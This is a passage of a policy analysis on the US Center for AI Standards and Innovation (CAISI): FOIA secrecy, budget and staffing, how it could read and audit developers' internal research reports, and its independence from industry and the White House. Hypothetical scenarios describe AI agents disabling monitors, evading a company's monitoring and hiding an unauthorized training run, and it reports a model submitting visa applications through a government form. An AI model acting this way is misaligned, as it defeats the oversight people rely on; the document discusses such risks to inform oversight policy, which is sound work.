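Congress has given NIST a special FOIA exemption before. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of confidential information* describes an exemption that covered the business operations and trade secrets of companies in an earlier NIST funding program. Any new exemption would have to specifically cite the FOIA provision that allows other statutes to create exemptions. This requirement applies to all secrecy laws passed since the OPEN FOIA Act of 2009, according to the FOIA text reprinted in a Supreme Court filing's *Statutory Appendix*. Some pending AI bills have their own confidentiality clauses.

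### What the public could lose

Stronger secrecy would also make it easier to hide danger. Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented in part in *Argus Leader*, warned against letting FOIA become useless whenever the government and a business both want secrecy. CAISI and the developers would often both want it. Suppose a report revealed that a company's agents had evaded its monitoring for two months. The company would want to avoid embarrassment, and CAISI would want to keep receiving frank reports. If neither disclosed the incident, the public would not learn about it or whether CAISI had responded.

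Protect Democracy Project makes a related argument in its request about the testing framework: when the criteria and participants are secret, outsiders can't tell whether officials favor companies that have given money to the president's political causes. Secret research reports would create the same problem if officials used them to decide which companies' models to restrict. The government could protect the companies' data and still publish the questions it asks, the rules for sharing the answers and the number of times it has acted on those answers.

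If CAISI published industry-wide figures, a carelessly prepared average might disclose legally protected information, because courts have sometimes applied Exemption 4 to government calculations based on companies' data. The simplest solution is to settle what will be public before companies file. CAISI could list on the reporting form a few items it will publish, such as a range for the share of computing power used by agents, and promise to keep everything else confidential. The case law supports this approach, because a company can hardly claim that an item is confidential after the agency has said it will publish that item.

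Congress would need more than an annual average for serious dangers. A law could require CAISI to notify the leaders of two named committees within seven days of asking a developer to stop using a model, and to include the relevant part of the developer's report. This would increase the risk of a leak, though a two-page notice would reveal less than a full report. GAO could also check each year whether CAISI had read the reports and followed up on the worrying ones, then publish its conclusions without the companies' data.

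## Staff, budget and technical skill

Laws and contracts could bring the reports to CAISI and keep them secret, but CAISI would also need staff to read them. It could probably read five developers' quarterly reports today. To check those reports thoroughly, it would need more people, including some with skills it doesn't seem to have.

### How many people work there

NIST does not appear to publish a headcount for CAISI, so the budget is the best guide to its size. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed*, a November 2025 report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), estimates that one CAISI employee costs about $342,000 a year, based on a $190,000 salary plus benefits and overhead. CAISI had about $15 million in fiscal year 2026, which ended on September 30. That would pay for at most 43 people if it spent nothing on computing or contracts, and $10 million would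 pay for at most 29. Guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies could add a few more.

NIST's *Careers at CAISI* describes six teams, which would average about five people each in an office of 30. Two test models' abilities in hacking and in chemistry and biology. An agent security team looks for ways to hijack or corrupt AI agents, and a frontier assessment team compares American and foreign models and briefs other officials. An applied systems team studies how people use AI in real work, and a partnerships team manages the agreements with developers. The six teams share seventeen tasks that the administration's AI Action Plan gave CAISI in July 2025.

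Hiring has been unsteady. In October 2025 the administration dismissed employees across NIST, BIS and the patent office during a government shutdown, although a judge temporarily blocked the firings, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025). That December, NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* invited AI experts to apply for federal jobs or come as guest researchers, and ExecutiveGov's *NIST’s CAISI Seeks Partners to Advance AI Action Plan Priorities* described the center as scaling up. But when NIST last updated the careers page, on September 30, 2026, none of the six teams was hiring. In November ABC News reported that staff had left CAISI, and a team of five can lose its only expert on a subject when one person leaves.

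### The budget

CAISI gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News. *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, a mid-2026 article in the AI policy publication Transformer, put the UK institute's funding at almost six times CAISI's and its staff at more than three times. The funding ratios differ because the article uses a figure of $15 million for CAISI, but both imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million.

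The extra $5 million came from a loan. In July 2024 the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances government computing projects, announced $10 million for the office, and the Institute for Progress counts half of it toward each of fiscal years 2025 and 2026. On that schedule the money ran out in September 2026. Agencies usually have five years to repay the fund. Egan and colleagues found that NIST had repaid 20 percent by November 2025, but could not tell which account the payments came from. If CAISI has to repay $2 million a year from its own budget, it will lose the equivalent of about six employees' cost.

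The annual appropriation has not grown in three years, although the administration has asked for more. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) proposed raising CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal year 2027 (the Institute for Progress gives the total as $27 million). The money would go to testing commercial models, analyzing Chinese ones and assessing the state of AI progress. Reading internal research reports could reasonably count as assessing AI progress, but the threats NIST names are in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology.

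### Proposals for a larger office

The Institute for Progress estimated that CAISI would need at least $26 million a year to run basic evaluations and $84 million to carry out everything in the AI Action Plan. Fist and colleagues, writing for the same think tank, put the staff for the $84 million budget at 184. They also cite a proposal of $50 million to $100 million from the America First Policy Institute, which former Trump officials founded. The CNAS plan is for 100 staff and $59.2 million, including $20 million for contracts, grants, events and travel.

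In June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously approved a bill that would authorize $20 million a year through 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount insufficient and offered, then withdrew, an amendment to raise it to $100 million. A House rule currently stops such a bill from authorizing more than $20 million, according to Transformer. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year and could provide less than the authorized amount.

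The table shows how many people each budget could employ at $342,000 each if CAISI bought nothing else.

| Budget | Amount per year | Planned staff | Maximum staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current appropriation | $10 million | Not public | 29 |
| House Science bill | $20 million | Not specified | 58 |
| Institute for Progress, basic version | $26 million | Not specified | 76 |
| President's 2027 request | $27–28 million | Not specified | 78–81 |
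| America First Policy Institute | $50–100 million | Not specified | 146–292 |
| Egan and colleagues | $59.2 million | 100 | 173 |
| Institute for Progress, full version | $84 million | 184 | 245 |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | Not specified | 292 |

The two detailed plans are mostly about testing. The CNAS plan has ten specialists each for hacking, biology and Chinese political influence on models, and 20 general evaluators and AI scientists. It has no separate line for staff to read companies' reports, even though it recommends preparing a plan to make information sharing mandatory. The largest item in the Institute for Progress plan is $24.6 million for developing evaluations and standards. Some of the planned staff could also read reports, but they would then have less time for the work the plans describe. Fist and colleagues treat $84 million as a minimum, since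 recognizing and managing rapid automation of AI research would probably take much more.

The Institute for Progress also calculates that the US would spend $850 million a year on AI evaluation if it devoted the same share of its government budget to it as the UK does. This comparison is not very informative, because the cost of understanding five companies depends on what those companies do, not on the size of the government.

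### Pay and hiring rules

Most white-collar federal employees are paid on the General Schedule, whose highest salary in the Washington area was $195,200 in 2025. The Institute for Progress uses that amount as the midpoint salary for CAISI's technical staff, so it expects many of them to need more. NIST can pay more through special categories for senior scientists and specialists, or through jobs exempt from the usual competitive hiring. Those routes help with a few senior people but would be harder to use for a whole office. The House bill would also cap the number of "critical technical experts" CAISI could hire. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment as well.

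Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House hearing in July 2026 that the experts CAISI needs could easily earn more in the private sector. According to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*, he said he wants an organization that can attract talented people for "tours of duty" and agreed that this takes money.

Short tours suit testing better than reading reports. A good tester can be useful within weeks, because the model is available to examine. Someone who reads one developer's quarterly reports for two years sees only eight of them, and may need the first two or three to learn how the company defines its terms. If that person leaves, the successor has to start again. Overlapping tours and careful notes would help, though the notes would be sensitive too.

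CAISI employees must be US citizens and work in person, which rules out many of the foreign researchers at American AI companies. CAISI has an office in downtown San Francisco, so researchers from nearby companies could join without moving. It can also offer access to unreleased models from several competitors, which no single company can match. The chance to publish may once have attracted researchers too, but CAISI has paused its public reports, so researchers who build their careers on published work have less reason to join. Senator Budd (2026) raised the pause in a June letter to two White House officials.

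### What CAISI does well

CAISI's published evaluations show that it can measure and compare models quickly. *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models* describes how it assessed DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. CAISI combined results from nine widely used public tests, in subjects such as coding, mathematics and cybersecurity, with results from PortBench, its own unpublished test of how well a model can rewrite a software tool in another programming language. Developers can train their models on public tests, deliberately or not, so PortBench is a useful check on the other scores. It also resembles the engineering work that AI agents do inside companies.

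CAISI and the UK institute published a preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, another Chinese model, in July 2026, the month it came out. They found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks, according to a letter to the Commerce Secretary from Representative Khanna (2026). Any reader of material-change filings would need to work at this speed. However, the two bodies presumably already had suitable hacking tests, and CAISI may have no equivalent for automated research. A March presentation by NIST (2026) lists tests of software engineering, which is only part of AI research, along with tests of reasoning, mathematics, dangerous knowledge and agent security.

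New tests can take much longer. Scale AI released DualChem, the first test from its partnership with CAISI, about 20 months after the two announced the partnership. Experts selected its 600 chemistry questions, and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed them. Scale then tried the test on about 30 models. FedScoop reports that models generally answered about half of the questions correctly, and the best about 67 percent. Models usually answered even when they identified a possible harmful use. They did not refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low.

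According to Scale's head of policy, Max Fenkell, the government chose chemistry as the subject and contributed its knowledge of risks and its ability to bring experts together, while Scale contributed expertise and capacity for building tests. Fenkell has a commercial reason to emphasize the company's part, but the division of labor is plausible for a small office that cannot employ specialists in every field. The same arrangement would be difficult to use for internal research reports, because a contractor checking a developer's computing logs would have to see company secrets, which it doesn't need to write chemistry questions. Developers might also reasonably object to Scale's involvement, since it builds testing systems for private companies as well as governments.

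The evidence on CAISI's ability to find problems is mixed. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that the UK institute found and none that CAISI found. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or found nothing that the companies considered worth listing. Its earlier discovery of serious flaws in ChatGPT Agent shows that its staff can do this work, but with a third as many people as the UK institute, they can't do as much of it.

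Transformer also reports that CAISI is widely thought to have some of the strongest technical talent in Washington. Its head of AI safety in mid-2026 was Paul Christiano, who previously led OpenAI's work on model alignment. Someone with that background could notice what was missing from a developer's account of its research. An office with only one or two such people would depend heavily on them for this, and they are also the people it would most want for testing.

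### Testing a model and auditing a company

A tester chooses the questions, sees the answers and can repeat the test if the result looks odd. An auditor tries to trace a figure that somebody else calculated back to the original records. The auditor must also check whether those records are complete, which may be the hardest part.

Suppose a developer reports that 30 percent of its computing went to autonomous AI work last quarter, and supplies logs covering 180 million chip-hours. An auditor learns that the company had 100,000 chips running for 90 days. That makes 100,000 × 90 × 24 = 216 million chip-hours, so 36 million are missing from the logs. If none of the missing hours involved autonomous work, the true share was 54 ÷ 216 = 25 percent. If all of them did, it was 90 ÷ 216, or about 42 percent. The missing hours might be repairs and idle time, or a research project the company left out.

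To resolve this, the auditor would ask for maintenance records, compare the logs with electricity use, and check who or what started perhaps 200 randomly chosen jobs. This requires someone who has managed a large computing cluster, working with someone trained to audit records. None of CAISI's six teams lists auditing among its activities, although the frontier assessment team builds computing systems for large evaluations and may have some of the technical knowledge needed. The rest of the Commerce Department could help. Fist and colleagues point out that the department's CHIPS Program Office has the government's leading experts on semiconductors.

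Research practices are harder to audit than chip-hours because much of the evidence isn't written down, and only interviews or observation would show whether employees follow the written rules. Fist and colleagues recommend placing CAISI staff inside the companies to learn about major research projects, internal deployments and attitudes to risk. Placing one person at each of five companies would use a sixth of the staff in an office of 30. Those people would probably learn more than colleagues reading reports in Washington, if the companies let them move around freely.

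Other parts of a report are much closer to what CAISI already does:

- **Success rates.** The applied systems team examines whether tests measure what they are supposed to, and studies how much AI raises people's productivity. It could judge whether a developer's figures on completed research tasks mean what they seem to.
- **Subversion logs.** The agent security team studies how AI systems cheat on their objectives and how attackers take them over, so it could interpret many of the incidents.
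- **Definitions.** Measurement is NIST's specialty. Its staff are well placed to write a form that makes five companies count the same things in the same way.

Evaluators also have useful experience with long, messy records. The Institute for Progress says they must comb through hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to see whether it solved a problem by brute force or failed only because the question was flawed. Reading a developer's incident log takes the same patience and suspicion. But nothing in the descriptions of CAISI's teams suggests experience with vetting employees or catching spies, which a reader of the confidential annex on insider threats would need.

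### An estimate of the reading load

The following estimate is illustrative. If five developers file quarterly, CAISI would get 20 regular filings a year. Assume that each takes 60 hours to read and compare with earlier filings, 40 hours for written questions and calls, and 60 hours for follow-up, or 160 hours in total. Assume also that each developer sends four material-change filings a year, and that each of these takes 40 hours. The annual load is then

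(20 × 160) + (20 × 40) = 4,000 hours.

An employee might have 1,600 hours a year for this work after leave, training and meetings, so the workload would occupy 2.5 people. The total hours seem plausible compared with BIS's 2024 estimate that companies would spend 5,000 hours a year preparing simpler reports.

The table uses different assumptions. For an "audit", it replaces the 60 hours of follow-up with 960, enough for four people to spend six weeks examining a company's computing logs, permissions and samples of human review.

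| Scenario | Hours per year | Full-time staff | Share of an office of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | 4,000 | 2.5 | 8% |
| Reading time doubles | 5,200 | 3.3 | 11% |
| Ten developers instead of five | 8,000 | 5.0 | 17% |
| A material-change filing every two weeks from each developer | 8,400 | 5.3 | 18% |
| One audit per developer each year | 8,500 | 5.3 | 18% |
| An audit of every quarterly filing | 22,000 | 13.8 | 46% |
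| Ten developers, with an audit of every quarterly filing | 44,000 | 27.5 | 92% |

CAISI's workload depends most on how deeply it follows up on reports. Doubling the reading time would add less than one person to the staff needed, while auditing every filing would multiply the total workload by five and a half. The definition of a "material" change matters much less, although a vague one could still double the work. With its present staff, CAISI could read every filing and ask sensible questions, and could probably audit each developer once a year if it cut back on testing. Auditing every quarter would require it to give up nearly half of its other work.

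CAISI would need more staff in busy periods than annual averages suggest. If all five quarterly filings arrived on the same day, finishing the 800 hours of work in two weeks would take ten people. Staggered deadlines would solve most of this problem, since one filing would then arrive every two or three weeks. Emergencies are harder to plan for. If a material-change filing revealed that agents had escaped a company's monitoring, five people might spend a month, or another 800 hours, on it. CAISI would probably need the same people to test the model involved.

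AI tools could save some of these hours, especially those spent sorting millions of computing jobs. CAISI would have to run the tools on its own secure machines, because sending one developer's logs to a model on a competitor's servers would expose them to that competitor. It would also need people to check the results, for the same reason developers need people to check their agents.

CAISI may be limited more by its mix of skills than by its staff hours. Even in the lightest scenario, it would want an AI researcher, a specialist in computing clusters, an auditor, a computer security expert, someone who understands insider threats and someone to manage filings and deadlines. Those six people would have a combined 9,600 hours a year, enough for all the reading, one audit of each developer and one serious emergency. At CNAS's cost per employee, they would cost about $2.1 million a year, a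 fifth of CAISI's current appropriation or a tenth of what the House bill would authorize.

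## The standards-and-innovation mandate, and independence from industry and the White House

Even skilled staff would take their priorities from CAISI's mission and their instructions from the officials above them. The mission combines testing AI models with helping the American companies that build them. During 2026 the White House took more control over who runs the office and what it may publish. Both facts matter to a developer deciding whether to confide in CAISI and to anyone who expects it to raise an alarm.

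### What the mission covers

The Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement made CAISI the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. Secretary Lutnick complained that national security had long been a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that CAISI would "evaluate and enhance U.S. innovation" while keeping commercial AI secure. In an opinion piece the next day, Carvao (2025) called this language somewhat contradictory because Lutnick wanted to hold companies to national security standards without letting those standards limit them.

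CAISI's duties also conflict with one another. Its staff look for dangerous abilities in American models, but they also help companies write voluntary standards, promote US "dominance" of international ones, and resist foreign rules that officials consider burdensome. If a confidential report showed that an American developer had lost track of what its research agents were doing, just as European officials were considering rules on internal deployment, CAISI would hold some of the best evidence for rules that its superiors might want it to oppose.

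The AI Action Plan of July 2025 brought CAISI's work somewhat closer to the risks of automated research. The plan's text, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), calls for the Pentagon's research agency to run a research program, with CAISI's help, on AI control, interpretability (understanding how models work) and resistance to attack. The House Science Committee's hearing paper *Advancing America’s AI Action Plan* (2026) defines AI control as ensuring that AI systems remain under human control. The plan also recommends that NIST and CAISI improve the government's ability to respond to AI incidents. It calls for CAISI to help the intelligence agencies gather information on advanced AI projects abroad, but includes no similar task for projects at American companies.

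Whether loss of human oversight falls within the mission depends on how broadly officials read it. Commerce told CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The words "such as" leave room for other risks, but "demonstrable" could exclude a danger that has not yet caused harm. Suppose a quarterly report contained three pieces of news:

- An internal model had disabled the software that monitored it.
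- The share of agents' work that people reviewed had fallen from 20 percent to 2 percent.
- Research was moving twice as fast as a year earlier.

The disabled monitor is a security failure, which falls easily within CAISI's mission. The drop in review has harmed nobody yet, so CAISI might treat it only as a topic for research on AI control. The faster research would fit best under CAISI's duty to assess international competition, and there it would count as good news. But someone worried about losing control of AI might find the combination of faster research and less review the most alarming part of the report.

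CAISI's staff could therefore justify reading about these risks, but a director could also justify ignoring them. The Commerce Secretary could resolve this ambiguity by adding a sentence to the mission, though a later Secretary could delete it.

### Confiding in an office that cannot punish

CAISI's friendliness to industry may be an advantage. Companies have shown CAISI dangerous flaws in their products partly because it helps them and has no power to fine them. Senator Budd, a Republican, described its staff as a trusted resource for the country's leading AI companies. According to ABC News, OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support. OpenAI probably did so both because it respects CAISI's work and because it prefers CAISI to a regulator.

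American aviation has relied on a similar idea for fifty years. On December 1, 1974, a TWA jet approaching Dulles Airport, near Washington, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. About six weeks earlier, a United crew had made nearly the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a program for reporting near misses, but many pilots did not want to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. NASA knew a lot about aviation and had no power over pilots, so the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead, through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which opened in 1976.

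A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller sends NASA an account of what went wrong. NASA's analysts read it, sometimes call the person for details, and then remove the name and other identifying facts. They alert the FAA and airlines to urgent hazards and put many of the anonymous reports in a public database. FAA rules forbid the agency from using the reports for enforcement, unless they concern accidents or crimes, which the program excludes. The FAA also waives penalties for many unintentional violations if the person reported them to NASA within ten days. NASA has received more than two million reports.

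This history supports the view that people tell more to a recipient that cannot punish them. But pilots also have a concrete reward for reporting and a written rule that restrains the regulator, while a developer that confides in CAISI has neither. NASA is also more independent of the FAA than CAISI is of BIS. The Commerce Secretary oversees both CAISI and BIS, while the Transportation Secretary, who oversees the FAA, has no authority over NASA.

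AI companies would be much harder to keep anonymous than pilots. There are hundreds of thousands of American pilots, so removing a name, date and flight number usually hides who made a mistake. With only five developers, a reader could often identify the company from the size of its computing cluster or the name of an internal tool. CAISI therefore could not publish useful case reports as freely as NASA does, and other developers would learn less from each incident.

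The rule against enforcement would also hinder regulators more in AI than in aviation. If the FAA never learns of a pilot's confession, it can still discover the violation from radar, flight recorders or its own inspectors. The government has few other sources of information about what happens inside an AI company. If BIS could not use a developer's report that its AI agents had escaped monitoring, it might have no other evidence to act on.

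The closest equivalent to the aviation system might be a channel for AI companies' employees to report to CAISI. Pilots report their own experiences, while a company's report passes through managers and lawyers. If 30 engineers at one developer wrote to CAISI that nobody had time to check the agents' work, and the developer's quarterly filing described thorough review, CAISI would know what to investigate. It would need to hide the engineers' identities from their employer, which might be difficult when only a few people knew about an incident.

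### Promoting an industry and watching it

The Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) is a less comfortable comparison. In 1954 Congress gave it the job of both encouraging a private nuclear industry and regulating its reactors. A decade later, experts working for the AEC updated an earlier study of severe reactor accidents and found that the larger reactors then being planned could cause much more damage. The AEC did not release their work until 1973, after critics demanded it under FOIA. In hearings that began in 1972, some of the AEC's own researchers expressed doubts about emergency cooling systems that the agency had accepted.

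Congress abolished the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) in 1974. It gave regulation to a new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), and research and development to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department. Many in Congress had concluded that one organization could not credibly both promote nuclear power and judge its safety.

CAISI has a milder conflict of interest than the AEC, which paid for reactor research, had staked its reputation on the technology's success, and could license an unsafe plant. CAISI neither finances AI companies nor approves their products. Its main reason to please them is that it needs their permission to test their models. The AEC's treatment of the accident study is still a useful warning, because the agency had its own reasons to keep bad news quiet, and no company had to bribe or threaten anyone. CAISI, which has "innovation" in its name, could develop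 similar reasons.

Breaking up CAISI would make little sense, because two offices of 15 people would each lack important experts, and Commerce already keeps its main enforcement agency separate. The conflict is mostly at the level of the Commerce Secretary, who must both promote American business and restrict some of what it sells. Transformer reported that some members of Congress have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy, State or War Department because Commerce's goal of economic growth could conflict with safety. Moving it might reduce the commercial pressure, but developers might then worry about military or intelligence uses of their reports.

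The 1974 reform also did less than its supporters hoped. In September 1977, a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, but corrected the mistake in time. Staff at the reactor's manufacturer and at the NRC knew about the event and some wrote warnings, but no clear warning reached the operators of a similar reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Those operators made much the same mistake in March 1979, and part of the reactor core melted. A presidential commission found that the NRC had been too preoccupied with licensing plants to give safety enough attention.

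The NRC had no duty to promote nuclear power, yet it failed to pass on a warning it had. For internal research reports, a clear rule about who must be told of a danger, and how soon, may help as much as moving CAISI to a different department.

### Three leaders in four months

CAISI's independence from the White House is a separate problem, and it became the more urgent one in 2026. In April, Collin Burns, who had recently worked as a researcher at Anthropic, became the head of CAISI. The White House removed him four days later. Transformer reports that observers attributed the move partly to the administration's hostility toward Anthropic, which had refused to let the Pentagon use its models without restrictions. The Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (2026) notes that the National Security Agency was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview at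 the time. If so, the government trusted Anthropic's model with intelligence work even though it apparently considered a former employee's connection to the company a problem.

Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, resigned on July 20 after about three months. A Commerce spokesperson gave no reason, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026), which also cites a report that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. Representative Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, has suggested that the White House forced out both men, though the evidence for this is much stronger for Burns than for Fall.

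Arvind Raman, NIST's director, then became acting head of CAISI. In August, Khanna cited reports that a nominee for the permanent job was still weeks away. ABC News found in November that CAISI still had no permanent leader. Raman also has the rest of NIST to run and could be replaced at CAISI at any time.

A company that filed reports at the end of April and the end of July would have written to two different heads of CAISI. Any informal agreement with Fall about who could see the first report might not have lasted after he left. Written rules would matter less if the same trusted person stayed for years, but companies cannot count on that.

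Burns's dismissal could also make it harder to hire people to read the reports. Many people who can interpret a report on automated research learned how at one of the companies that would file it. CAISI could address legitimate concerns about letting someone who recently worked for Anthropic read OpenAI's secrets by keeping that person away from certain files. But if the White House objects to anyone from a company it is on bad terms with, an expert can't know which former employer will be unacceptable next year.

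### The halt in publication

The pause in CAISI's public model reviews began in June 2026, while officials were carrying out the president's new executive order on AI. Gizmodo, citing the Wall Street Journal, names National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross as one of the officials who ordered it. The officials were increasingly worried that people could use advanced models for cyberattacks or to develop biological weapons. It is reasonable to withhold some test results for this reason, since a detailed report on what models can do might help an attacker choose one.

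However, security does not easily explain everything that disappeared. Transformer reports that in May Commerce removed a section of its website on the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, without giving a reason. Khanna cites reports that CAISI had stopped publishing its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. It is hard to see how those findings would help a hacker, and the Action Plan had specifically told CAISI to study the subject and publish evaluations "as appropriate".

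The halt was also incomplete. In July, NIST published the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with the UK institute. Officials seem to have made exceptions, and this one suited the administration's interest in showing the dangers of Chinese AI. Outsiders can't tell from one exception whether officials have a policy of publishing only bad news about foreign models, because they don't know what officials held back.

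Members of Congress from both parties objected. Budd wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on June 26, earlier than the August date ABC News gives for Congress's questions. He argued that public evaluations help other researchers and let businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models, and asked the White House to let CAISI publish as much as possible. On August 13, Khanna asked Lutnick to justify by September 1 the halt, the removal of the documents and the leadership changes. The White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI that ABC News asked that autumn.

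Other White House offices have been similarly reluctant. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reported in November that Cairncross's office had declined to release key documents about the voluntary testing framework. In September, the administration had reached an agreement about the records with Protect Democracy Project, which had sued under FOIA.

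The halt would not directly affect internal research reports, which would be confidential anyway, but it would affect what the public gets in return for that secrecy. If CAISI wrote an annual summary showing that human review had declined across the industry, the officials who paused its model reports could presumably pause the summary too.

### The White House and the Super Intelligence Force

Two former government officials told ABC News that CAISI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The two spoke anonymously to protect current staff, and the article does not name the office. No published order or memorandum appears to describe the arrangement, so it is unclear whether the White House only receives updates or can tell CAISI what to test and what to conclude.

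CAISI may be connected to the Super Intelligence Force, but there is no public evidence of a formal link. The Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, coordinates federal policy and handles the government's contacts with AI companies, consumers, religious organizations and operators of critical infrastructure. Open Magazine names its four leaders as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief; and Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

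The Force has already started receiving reports from developers. On October 8, Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public form on the department's website, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and the model did not break into any of its systems. The next day, the Force declared that AI companies must notify the government of security incidents and fix the problems. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) first reported the declaration, and *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) described it as the Force's first "action".

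Axios reported in September that the administration's secret testing framework had no process for companies to publicly report incidents involving unreleased models. Companies could not easily check the details because the White House had shown them the final framework at a meeting without letting them copy it.

The Force called the new duty mandatory, but its statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement, according to *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). A company would have good political reasons to obey, but it could reasonably ask which law required it to. The duty also covers only incidents, so companies would still need a recipient for regular figures on computing, human review and the work that agents do.

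Sending incident notices to the Force and quarterly reports to CAISI could make both harder to understand. Suppose the Force receives 12 incident notices from one company and three from another. The first company might be more careless, or it might run ten times as many agents and monitor them better. With both companies' quarterly reports, CAISI could tell which, but only if the Force shared the notices.

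### Influence at the price of independence

ABC News reports that critics of closer White House control fear officials will change or suppress CAISI's findings to please technology companies. Others think closer control could bring CAISI more prominence and possibly more money. Both outcomes are plausible, and they could happen together.

CAISI's experience in June supports the more hopeful view, because an office that senior officials ignore cannot do much with an alarming report. CAISI was formally a technical office at some distance from the president, and it had little say in the most important decisions. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested one of Anthropic's models days before the government forced the company to withdraw it, and that Fall was briefed on what the models could do. But the outcome depended largely on a struggle among people with access to the president,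 including David Sacks, Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and several business leaders. In July, the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, and did not name CAISI among the agencies involved.

The UK's AI Security Institute is closer to the head of government than CAISI is, and has more influence. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI. Developers' safety documents credit the institute with finding flaws in their models, which suggests that an agency can be close to political leaders and still do good technical work. However, the institute also has a much larger budget and staff than CAISI, and its findings reach the public through those documents.

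CAISI would be getting close to political power while it has no permanent director and its reports no longer reach the public regularly. If a White House adviser changed a conclusion, nobody outside government could compare the new version with the original. Records might also become harder to obtain, because FOIA does not cover the president's immediate staff or White House units that only advise the president. A company might welcome that protection from journalists, but it should worry about which advisers and outside business leaders could learn what it reported.

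Making CAISI an independent agency might not solve the problem. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that two recent Supreme Court decisions will erode neutral technical oversight by federal agencies. *Loper Bright* ended courts' deference to agencies' reasonable readings of unclear laws, and *Slaughter* concerned the president's power to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission. The federation instead proposes a government clearinghouse, funded by an opt-in industry fee, that would accredit private auditors and assign them to AI companies. Because companies could not choose their auditors, an auditor would have less reason to favor them. The White House would also find it harder to dismiss a private auditor than a CAISI director, but political appointees could still influence whom the clearinghouse accredited.

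### What could happen to an alarming report

Suppose a developer tells CAISI that its AI agents started a large training run without permission and hid it from the company's monitors for nine days. The table separates what public evidence shows about where that report would likely go from what is only inferred.

| Stage | Public evidence | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Arrival | CAISI may accept voluntary reports, but no law requires the developer to send one | A developer would risk making such an admission |
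| Assessment | CAISI tests models and can consult experts from other agencies | Staff would treat the failure as part of their mission and get access to the model |
| Supervision | NIST's director runs CAISI; two former officials describe informal reporting to a White House office | That office would see an individual company's report |
| Decision | Senior White House and cabinet officials largely settled the June dispute over Anthropic's models | A similar group would decide, possibly with the Force |
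| Disclosure | Officials paused CAISI's public model reports in June | Congress and the public would learn nothing unless someone in government chose to tell them |

The route could work very well. A CAISI official might explain the danger to the White House that afternoon, and a call from Wiles to the company's chief executive would probably stop the training run faster than a letter from NIST. It could also fail without the public knowing. An adviser might worry that the news would hurt the stock market or help China, and ask CAISI to describe the episode as a minor software fault. If the company was on bad terms with the administration, officials might instead exaggerate the danger to justify a restriction. There is no public evidence that anyone has treated a developer's confidential report in any of these ways.

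A report's chance of reaching someone able to act depends heavily on how many people can stop it. Suppose it must pass through four offices, each with an 80 percent chance of sending it on accurately. It would get through with probability 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. If CAISI also had to send it directly to a second recipient through two equally reliable offices, that route would succeed 64 percent of the time. The chance that at least one route worked would be 1 − (0.59 × 0.36), or about 79 percent, assuming the routes failed independently. Two routes controlled by the same White House staff would give much less protection.

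Federal law already protects CAISI employees who take evidence of a serious danger to public safety to their department's inspector general, although the president can dismiss the inspector general. An employee who did this would risk good relations with superiors over a judgment that might be wrong. CAISI could reduce the need for such reports by requiring its technical staff to record their conclusions in a signed memo that supervisors may answer but not edit. Auditors working for Congress could then compare the memo with what the White House received.

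## Bills that would name a recipient, and CAISI's place in each

Congress could pass a law specifying who receives an alarming report and what that official may do with it. By early December 2026, members had proposed several ways to do this, but none had become law. Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 bills had reached the House floor by September 17. Bills still pending when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will expire and have to be reintroduced.

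The drafts gave the government more power over AI companies as the year went on, but they were much less consistent about CAISI. In June it was the legal recipient of reports, and by July it had no stated role in the main bill. In December another bill included CAISI again and gave it the power to limit how fast a company's AI improves.

### A draft that would write CAISI into law

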